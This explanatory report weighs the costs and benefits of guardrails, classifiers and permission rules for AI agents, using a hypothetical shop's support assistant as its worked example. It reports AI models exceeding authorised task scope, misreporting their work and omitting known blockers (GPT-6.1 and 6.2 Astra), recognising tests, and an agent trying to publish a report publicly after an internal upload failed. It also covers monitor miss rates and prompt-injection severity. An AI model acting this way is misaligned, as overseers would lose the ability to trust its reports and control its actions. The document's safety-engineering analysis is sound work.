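Anthropic's check on its coding agent has a fast first stage and a slower second stage, which re-examines only what the first one flags. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both together:

| | Wrong blocks (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
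| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The increase in misses is about five actions.

Is the second stage worth having? Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, which is an assumption, since Anthropic gives no such figure. In every 1,000 actions, the second stage then avoids about 81 wrong blocks (8.1% of 999) and adds about 0.104 misses (10.4% of one). It pays if

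cost of a miss < (81 ÷ 0.104) × cost of a wrong block

so a miss has to cost less than about 780 wrong blocks, ignoring what the second stage costs to run. If the true miss rate for both stages is 9%, the limit rises to about 3,400 wrong blocks, and if it is 30%, the limit falls to about 350.

The assumed share of dangerous actions, q, has an even larger effect. The limit is about 0.78 × (1 − q)/q wrong blocks, which is 77 when one action in 100 is dangerous and 78,000 when one in 100,000 is.

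A single wrong block does little harm in this product. According to Anthropic, it leads to one retry, in which the agent reconsiders and usually finds another way. If a retry costs five cents, 780 of them cost $39, far less than a deleted database. On those numbers, Anthropic should have kept the strict first stage, unless dangerous actions are much rarer than one in 1,000 or frequent wrong blocks do more harm than the retries alone. The harm probably is greater, because after 20 blocks in a session the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Wrong blocks alone would reach that limit in about 235 checked actions at a rate of 8.5%, and in 5,000 at 0.4%. The user would then be approving actions by hand again, and Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands that way.

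The shop can apply the same formula to refunds. One refund in 100 is wrong, so if a check had these error rates, its second stage would save money as long as a wrong refund costs less than 77 × $6, or about $460. A wrong refund costs $150, so the shop would want both stages.

Anthropic later strengthened the check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic's August 2026 report gives no new rate of wrong blocks, so the net gain is unknown. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, says about 10% of its sessions include a block but does not say how many of those blocks were right.

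### Filters in production and in tests

Filters vary widely in how much delay they add and how many legitimate messages they block. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. A language model reads each request and each reply, compares it with a list of what that agent is for, and answers "allow" or "block". By Uber's own count, in production it wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and misses less than 2% of those it should stop. Customers wouldn't notice the delay, since in load tests half of the calls took at most 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% took at most about 61, excluding network time.

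Smaller models did badly at this job. The smallest one Uber tried approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the one it deployed approved 99% to 100%. Another candidate missed 7% of generic attacks, compared with 15% for the deployed model, but it wrongly blocked up to 4% of legitimate requests and took 150 milliseconds instead of 95 in that comparison. Uber accepted more missed attacks in exchange for speed and fewer wrong blocks. That trade is reasonable when an agent's typical misuse is an off-topic question, but it is a poor one if the agent can empty an account.

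On a public test that Pal and colleagues built, the filter's errors depended heavily on how they described the agent:

| What the filter receives | Wrong blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 3.7% | 25.0% |
| A list of permitted requests | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| The same list after one revision | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| The revised list plus a list of forbidden requests | 8.2% | 2.0% |

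For the revision, the team reviewed the filter's errors once and reworded the list, which halved the misses without adding wrong blocks. The list of forbidden requests reduces misses by another 2.7 percentage points but increases wrong blocks by 4.6 points. If one request in 100 deserves blocking, that list is worth adding only if a miss does more harm than about 170 wrong blocks.

Other filters would be unusable in the shop. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that an off-the-shelf classifier wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions, such as whether a certain post would be a crime, that contained sensitive words. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guardrails on agents that carry out physical tasks, and the rate of wrong blocks ranged from about 3% to 27% in one comparison. The agent completed 62% of its harmless tasks without a guardrail and 45% with the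 one that made the most wrong blocks. One guardrail made the agent 20 times slower. That delay comes from the guardrail's design and is avoidable, since models that classify text directly took 29 to 68 milliseconds per input in *RealGuard* (2026).

As with model graders, most of a filter's alerts are false when failures are rare. In *StepShield* (2026), a model used as a judge caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of normal ones. Because 8.1% of the runs were rogue, about 60% of its alerts were correct. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% would be correct. A set of fixed rules caught 86% of rogue runs but flagged 78% of normal ones, so it would do more harm than good if every alert stopped the agent.

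The shop also has to convert most published rates before comparing them with its 1.4%, because they count messages or actions and its figure counts conversations. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of replies and a conversation has five replies, it wrongly stops up to 2% of conversations, enough for the shop to lose money on the check.

### Other ways to spend the money

Limiting what the assistant can access is often the cheapest protection against large losses. A refund limit in ordinary code costs almost nothing per conversation, adds no noticeable delay, and works however badly the model behaves. It doesn't stop the assistant from misstating a policy, which requires no access.

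Limits can also remove something a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests models that predict which permissions a task requires and withhold the rest. A small specialised model withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, a general model, did so in 11%, but it also granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need. The paper recommends the specialised model when the system only observes, and Claude Haiku when the system enforces its decisions and tasks have to finish. The shop can avoid this problem by setting its limits by hand, because they are few and fixed.

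Human review suits rare and expensive actions. Having staff read the 25,000 conversations that contain a policy statement, at $0.50 each, would cost $12,500 a month. That is more than the entire $12,000 loss, so the review would lose money even if staff caught every error. Reviewing the few refunds above $100 costs little by comparison.

Better instructions and information prevent the failure instead of catching it, so they cause no wrong blocks if they work as intended. Suppose half of the wrong policy statements come from outdated pages, and keeping the assistant's copy up to date costs $1,000 a month. Updating it would save $6,000, for a net gain of $5,000, nearly twice the gain from checking every conversation.

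The new pages also make the check a bad purchase, because with 150 wrong statements left, it would save $4,800 and cost $7,000. If the shop had installed the check first, it would be worth removing once the pages were added, or at least restricting to the conversations that need it. Teams should therefore fix known causes of failures before pricing a guardrail, and recalculate when they change the model, because a better model leaves fewer failures for the guardrail to catch.

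Training can reduce the failure rate in the same way, but few product teams train their own models. Most can choose a different model instead, and should compare its extra price with the loss it avoids.

Output filters also have trouble with mistakes that look normal. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that plausible but wrong financial or medical advice contains no forbidden words. They work for Luminos.AI, an AI risk company, so they have an interest in finding filters inadequate, and their description fits keyword filters better than a model that reads the policy. But a wrong return date is this kind of error, and a filter can recognise it only by checking the facts.

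### Guardrails that fail together

Many teams stack several guardrails so that one catches what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this with the Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. If two guardrails each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they both miss the same failures, together they still miss 10%, and the second guardrail adds cost without catching anything more.

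*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much the misses of different guardrails overlap. The experiment used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. Four language models and a set of 174 fixed text-pattern rules checked each action.

| Pair | Misses separately | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
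| Fixed rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each of the two judges missed 59 dangerous actions. The second judge caught 89.5% of dangerous actions overall, but only 30 (51%) of the 59 that the first had missed. The fixed rules were slightly less accurate on their own, but they caught 52 of those 59.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. When Yang added a DeepSeek model, its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as theirs did with each other. This is partly because some actions are hard for every model to judge. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess overlap, depending on the measure, but the data aren't enough to determine the true share.

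Improving one guardrail in isolation can therefore be wasted effort. Yang added rules about cloud services, which cut the fixed rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals to a person count as misses. But the combination of rules and three judges caught no more dangerous actions than before, because the judges had already caught the ones the new rules found.

The rules are weak outside the fields they were written for, where they missed 52.9% of the actions in one test set. On actions collected by another team, every guardrail missed most of the dangerous ones, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about halfway between what unrelated misses would produce and complete overlap. No one adapted attacks to the guardrails in these tests, and Yang says the data don't prove that the rules and the judges fail independently.

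Handing doubtful cases to a person can make a guardrail look better than it is. One judge let 8 of the 560 dangerous actions through and referred 47 to a human. If every referral counts as a catch, the judge missed 1.4%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the referred actions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the combined miss rate is 8.7%. People can also miss the same things a model misses. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to those of Anthropic's check, they would have stopped about 16 of the commands it let through, but they stopped six.

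Whether a second policy check pays for itself at the shop can depend on how much its misses overlap with the first check's. The first check leaves 60 wrong statements a month. Suppose the second would catch 80% of wrong statements if used alone, costs $1,000 to run, and wrongly blocks 0.1% of conversations, which costs another $600. If the two checks' misses are unrelated, the second catches 48 of the 60 and saves $1,920, for a net gain of $320. If their misses overlap more and it catches only 30, it saves $1,200, for a net loss of $400. Overlap among wrong blocks would reduce the cost a little, because a legitimate reply blocked by both checks does the damage only once.

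Two checks can miss exactly the same errors if they rely on the same source. If both compare replies with the same outdated policy page, they will pass the same wrong answer every time, whichever models they use.

A team should therefore test a second guardrail on the failures the first one missed. That gets harder as the first guardrail improves. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that nobody can measure shared failures when one safeguard almost never fails in the test. Within a month or two, the shop's policy check would miss enough wrong statements for a useful test. Data disclosures happen only about once a month even without a guardrail, so the team would have to build test cases for them itself.

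## How do the estimates become operating policy?

The shop has estimated what its failures cost and worked out which guardrails save more money than they cost. These estimates affect operations only once the team turns them into rules about what the assistant may do alone, which model it runs on, when an alarm goes off, which problems people look at first, and who pays for the remaining losses.

### What the system may do alone

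In the automatic mode of its coding agent, Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers, and each tier amounts to a judgement about whether the expected loss from a mistake justifies a check. A mistake in reading or searching files does almost no harm, so a check isn't worthwhile. The agent may get edits inside the project wrong quite often, but the user can reverse them, so Anthropic accepts the errors to avoid the delay. For everything else, such as shell commands, the expected loss justifies an automatic check on each action but not an interruption for the user.

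The shop can't copy these tiers unchanged. Reading a file is usually harmless in a coding tool because the file already belongs to the user, and the danger comes when the agent sends it somewhere. But the support assistant's most expensive failure starts when it opens the wrong customer's record.

Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules for which of the checked actions to block. Some cover actions that can't be undone, such as overwriting a project's history. Others cover changes that would hide later failures, such as switching off logs. The rest stop the agent from using code or credentials it has no reason to trust, and from interfering with other people's work, such as a colleague's running job.

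Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. It describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Deleting the public copy afterwards doesn't help if somebody has already read it. An absolute ban treats the loss as so large, or so hard to estimate, that no probability of error is low enough for the agent to go ahead. The ban also stops some legitimate uploads. A user who needs one has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally, so a person makes the decision. An organisation can add its own bans, which hold even when an employee asks for an exception.

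The agent goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks are a sign that either the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous or the check is wrong about the task, and a person should review both cases. If wrong blocks occurred independently at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured in March, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million tries. They will be more common in practice, because an agent that retries a legitimate action will probably trigger the same rule again. When the agent runs unattended, Anthropic ends the run instead, treating unfinished work as less harmful than continued risk.

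A policy also has to define what counts as permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. Anthropic treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For the shop, a customer's "yes, go ahead" about a delivery fee shouldn't authorise a refund of the whole order.

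The shop's estimates from earlier lead to rules like these:

| Action | Rule | Estimate behind it |
|---|---|---|
| State a policy | Answer if at least 85% sure, otherwise hand over | A wrong statement costs $40, a needless refusal $6 |
| Open the logged-in customer's record | Go ahead | The customer may see it anyway |
| Refund up to $100 | Pay if the chance of error is below 2.5%, ask staff up to 4.1%, otherwise hand over | Reviewers catch 13.6% of errors |
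| Refund above $100 | Staff approve | Few cases, larger losses |
| Open anyone else's record | Never, with the ban in ordinary code | Failure budget of one in a million |

### Releasing a model

The supplier makes another of these decisions before the shop is involved, when it chooses which model versions to release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that during testing the model tended to exceed the authorised scope of a task without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would rely on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

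The same model had improved in another respect: it was less "lazy" when a task got difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the choice as a trade-off. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which gives the interview in Greek, reports her as saying that a model has to stay within its limits without lazily giving up when it meets an obstacle.

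That trade can benefit one product and cause large losses in another. If an update halves the shop's needless refusals from 4,000 a month to 2,000 but raises unauthorised refunds from 20 to 50, the shop saves $12,000 and loses $4,500, so it should accept the update. If the same update also gives a coding product 2,000 fewer needless refusals and 30 more oversteps, but each overstep there costs $10,000 on average, the coding company saves $12,000 and loses $300,000. A supplier that sells one model to both has good reason to choose the limit on oversteps that suits the coding product, because the shop would forgo a net $7,500 a month without the update, while the coding company would lose a net $288,000 with it.

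None of these accounts gives a failure rate or a threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI weighed the benefits against the harm or applied a fixed limit that no benefit could offset.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model follows the user's directions more closely when it makes slides, documents and spreadsheets. It also reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

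The new model hasn't fully solved the reporting problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's overview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI was evidently willing to release a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra on this point. It is unclear how the released model compares with the shelved version.

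Such omissions make other failures more expensive because people catch them later. Suppose a policy page fails to load and the assistant answers from memory. If the assistant leaves the problem out of its notes, staff might catch 50% of the resulting errors in time instead of 80%. By the shop's earlier figures, that would raise the average loss from $19 to $40.

### Counting failures against a budget

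Once the product is running, the team needs to know when its failures have become too frequent or too costly. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes a weighted budget for each product. A critical failure counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The share of the budget used is

U = (sum of weights) ÷ (N/1,000) ÷ B

where N is the number of requests and B the weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests. B is 1 for products that make critical decisions, 5 for those that deal with customers, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. Below 50% the product is "healthy", from 50% it is "elevated", from 80% it gets a warning, and above 100% it has breached its budget.

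Bajaj's example is a financial company with three products:

| Product | Requests a month | Failures | Weighted failures | Budget per 1,000 | Share used, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit decisions | 100,000 | 1 critical, 1 high | 5 | 1 | 5% |
| Customer chatbot | 500,000 | 2 high | 4 | 5 | 0.16% |
| Internal search | 50,000 | None | 0 | 20 | 0% |

The paper reports 50% and "WARNING" for credit decisions, but its formula gives 5%, which counts as healthy. Even 50% would count only as elevated, not a warning. The mistake makes the scheme look much stricter than it is. Under the formula, the credit product could make 33 critical errors every month and stay within its budget, and the chatbot could make 833.

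Applied to the shop's accounts, the weights give a very different picture from the costs. The severity labels below are one reasonable way to assign them:

| Failure category | Weight | Failures a month | Share of weighted total | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 0.5 (low) | 4,000 | 60% | 40% |
| Broken format | 0.5 (low) | 2,000 | 30% | 2% |
| Wrong policy stated | 1 (medium) | 300 | 9% | 20% |
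| Unauthorised refund | 2 (high) | 20 | 1% | 5% |
| Another customer's data disclosed | 3 (critical) | 1 | 0.1% | 33% |

If disclosures rose from one a month to ten, the shop's monthly cost would rise from $60,000 to $240,000, but the weighted total would rise by less than 1%. With weights of 3 and 2, a disclosure counts one and a half times as much as an unauthorised refund, although it costs about 133 times as much. Across all five categories, the shop's largest loss is 40,000 times its smallest, but the largest weight is only six times the smallest, so the weights can't represent how much the losses differ. The scheme distinguishes between products better than between failures because products also have different budgets. A critical failure in a credit product uses up 600 times as much of its budget as a low one does in an equally busy experiment.

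Weighting failures in proportion to their losses would correct the ranking, but the total would be an unreliable alarm because it would be $40,000 in a month without a disclosure and $100,000 in a month with three, even if the assistant hadn't changed. It would be better to give disclosures a separate budget, as Abbas and colleagues do with harms that have no defensible price. At a budget of one in a million conversations, the shop would expect a disclosure every ten months. A single disclosure in a month doesn't prove that the rate is over budget, since that happens in about 10% of months even when the rate is exactly on budget. Two or more would occur in less than 0.5% of months at that rate, so the shop should then suspend the assistant's access to records until somebody finds the cause.

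A budget also counts only the failures that someone notices. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from public records, and in 19 of them no alarm went off and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The sample favours severe cases that reached courts, regulators or the press, so the true share of silent failures could be higher or lower. But a team that misses half of its failures will see only half of its real budget use, and may mistake poor monitoring for a good product. Bajaj therefore wants teams with the strictest budget to show that they can detect failures at a rate of one in 1,000.

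### Which reports come first

When somebody reports a problem, the team has to decide how urgent it is. Microsoft publishes a severity classification for vulnerabilities in its AI systems and rates prompt injection by its effect:

| What the injected instruction achieves | Severity |
|---|---|
| Takes another user's data, or acts with that user's privileges, without any click | Critical |
| Does the same after the user clicks at least once | Important |
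| Only influences the model's output | None listed |

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in one of the shop's order notes. The same trick can get different ratings depending on its effect. The problem is critical if the assistant sends out another customer's address on its own, important if a member of staff has to click a link first, and unrated if the assistant only answers in rhyme.

Microsoft rates a leak by the kind of data it exposes. It rates a way to extract other users' messages as important if the messages are confidential, and low if they are general or public. It doesn't treat extracting the system prompt as a vulnerability, so operators shouldn't keep secrets there. Its ratings also take account of how easy an attack is, so they include some likelihood as well as severity.

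Lowering a failure from critical to important because it requires a click assumes that the click prevents much of the harm. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. If an attacker can get people to click at a similar rate, requiring a click prevents about a seventh of the harm. People may be more careful with a strange link than with their fiftieth permission prompt, but a team that adopts these levels should test whether its own users are.

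Microsoft's security team uses the classification to sort incoming reports, and its bounty program uses the same ratings to determine which reports earn a payment. Under the late-2024 terms for Copilot, its AI assistant, Microsoft offered $12,000 to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability, $4,000 to $12,000 for an important one and nothing for the rest, though an unpaid report could still lead to a fix. The amount within each range depended on the quality of the report, so a critical finding earned about three times as much as an important one of the same quality. The losses from the two kinds of vulnerability need not differ by the same ratio, because a bounty only has to be large enough to get people to look for problems and report them.

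The program generally excluded injections that affect only the attacker, which is sensible because someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting him harms nobody else. It also excluded inaccurate answers. Air Canada's chatbot gave an inaccurate answer with no attacker involved, so a scheme like this would have excluded it. An earlier Microsoft triage guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) drew on research into both malicious and accidental failures, but covered only the malicious ones. Microsoft now accepts some reports about harmful content, which it classes as in or out of scope without a severity rating. The shop needs a second queue for accidental failures, ordered by expected cost. Otherwise, nobody will triage needless refusals, its most expensive category.

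Other vendors that define what is in scope draw the line in similar places. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that supply models, 8% offered no reporting channel and 48% mentioned AI. Policies treated prompt injection as in scope 71% of the time, but jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) only 27% of the time and hallucinations 17%.

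These exclusions don't match where the harm occurs. When Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of 1,130 AI incidents, most of the incidents concerned unsafe content, while the vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The vendors have a practical reason, because a wrong answer may have no single fault to repair and they would be paying bounties indefinitely if they paid for each one. A supplier may well refuse to investigate the failures that cost the shop most, so it is best to ask about this before signing the contract.

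### Contracts and insurance

The shop's contract with its supplier usually lets it pass back very little of a loss. Suppliers of software and models commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the past year. If the shop pays $1,000 a month, it could recover at most $12,000, even for a $450,000 claim that the model caused. It can't easily pass the loss on to customers either. Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, even though the chatbot linked to the correct rule.

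Ordinary liability insurance may once have covered such a claim because the policy didn't mention AI. Insurers have begun to write AI exclusions. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Because these clauses are optional, two similar shops can have quite different cover.

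Businesses can also buy specialist cover for AI tools that underperform, which a Canadian firm, Armilla, began to offer in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. Such a policy pays out only if the tool performs worse than the insurer expected from an initial assessment, as when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The shop's 300 wrong policy statements a month would be part of the expected performance, so the shop would still pay for them itself.

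Insurance makes a loss easier to survive but doesn't reduce the average loss. If the shop has one disclosure a month, and each has a 4% chance of leading to a $450,000 claim, it has a 38% chance of at least one claim in a year and expected claims of $216,000. An insurer would charge more than that for full cover. If the shop cut disclosures to its budget of one every ten months, expected claims would fall to $21,600 a year. If the premium fell in line with the risk, it would drop by at least $16,200 a month, which would cover about half of the $30,000 a month that the improvement costs in the earlier example.

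Premiums will reflect the risk only if the insurer can measure it. Like the shop, the insurer has few claims to learn from, and the model changes every few months. Liability cover also pays only for claims that people bring, so the customer who gave up her $80 refund gets nothing.

### How teams limit and supervise agents

Most teams seem to rely on simpler controls than those described so far. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a December 2025 study, surveyed 306 practitioners and included 20 detailed case studies. It found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. Short runs limit how far a mistake can spread, so these teams may be controlling their losses quite well without calculating them. But the study's main findings don't show whether any team estimates the cost of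 a failure.

Recording what agents do is more common than testing them. In a late 2025 LangChain survey, about 89% of respondents had tools to track their agents' steps, and about 52% tested agents on fixed sets of cases. LangChain sells products for both purposes, and its respondents are probably more interested in such tools than most.

Data from 2026 suggest that users loosen the controls they are given. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Anthropic's command-line tool had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. These users may have judged, correctly, that the prompts weren't worth their time, but few of them can have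 weighed the time saved against the damage from a deleted database. Anthropic's automatic mode now ignores the broadest of these rules while running, and company administrators can set the mode for everyone or turn it off.

No published study appears to show that weighting failures by cost reduces losses. Bajaj checks whether people can sort incidents into categories consistently, not whether budgets prevent incidents. The nearest evidence is an experiment by He and colleagues, in which extra computing for the most severe coding tasks cut the weighted loss by about a tenth. That result came from stored runs and chosen weights, and no money was involved.

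A direct test would be difficult because the failures that matter most are rare. Suppose one group of shops sets its rules by cost and another by pass rate. If each shop in the second group averages one disclosure a month and the first group has half that rate, a study would need about 47 months of shop traffic in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large platform with many similar customers could collect that much data in a few weeks, which is unrealistic for a single shop.

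### Who sets the losses

Small changes to an estimate can reverse a decision, and the people who make the estimate often care about the outcome. The shop's policy check costs $7,000 a month, including wrong blocks, and prevents 240 wrong statements. It pays for itself if each wrong statement would have cost the shop $40, but not if each would have cost $29. A manager who dislikes the check only has to argue that the loss is $11 lower, and the security team can get the check approved just as easily by rounding up.

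Severity ratings have the same weakness. Microsoft rates the vulnerabilities in its own products, pays bounties according to the rating, and reserves the right to classify anything its list doesn't cover. Earlier research reviewed by Piao and colleagues found that disputes over severity regularly frustrate people who report bugs. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise judge their models against standards they set themselves. An outsider can't tell from a published rating whether the company has been fair.

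Bajaj wants legal, compliance, product and engineering staff to agree on a product's budget before anyone chooses a model. A team that already has a favourite model will be tempted to set a budget the model can meet. The shop can likewise write down each loss figure, with its source and date, before it prices a guardrail. Every few months, someone outside the product team should compare the figures with what the shop actually paid in refunds, staff time and claims. The comparison won't capture losses from customers who left without complaining, so it would also help to call a few people the assistant turned down.

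### After a model update

A model update can change every failure rate at once, but most of the losses stay the same. A wrong policy statement, for example, still costs $40. The threshold for asking about a refund, c/(dL), can also stay the same because it doesn't include the failure rate. The team does have to remeasure how often each failure happens, how well the assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and how many of the new model's mistakes the guardrails catch.

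The team may not know that the supplier has updated the model. Bajaj cites developers who noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 followed instructions differently, although nobody had announced a change. Reports appeared on forums about a week later, and no monitoring alarm had gone off. The shop handles about 23,000 conversations in a week. If the rate of wrong policy statements had doubled from 0.3% to 0.6%, staff who read 100 chats a day would have seen about four wrong statements that week instead of two, a difference they could easily attribute to chance. Bajaj recommends tracking signals that are easy to collect, such as the length of replies and their similarity to earlier ones. A jump in these is a reason to rerun the team's tests, though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the shop can also choose when to switch to the new one.

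A model that is better overall can still be worse in the category that matters to a product, as GPT-6.1 Astra was on scope. The GPT-6.2 card's overview mentions two more changes that an operator should check. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well, which could raise or lower the shop's needless refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so a clean result on an obvious test may be weaker evidence of how it behaves with customers. Replaying real conversations should help with this. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from its coding product.

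Disclosures are too rare to measure afresh after each update, so the team has to decide how much weight to give the old model's record. Earlier, the shop combined one disclosure in 100,000 old conversations with none in 1,000 new ones and got a rate of about one in 100,000. Counting the old record at a tenth of its size gives nearly the same rate, 0.1/11,000. But if there is one disclosure in the first 1,000 new conversations, the estimate rises to one in 50,000 with the old record counted in full, and to one in 10,000 with it counted at a tenth. At one in 10,000, the shop would expect ten disclosures a month, costing $200,000, which is enough for it to return to the old model while it investigates.
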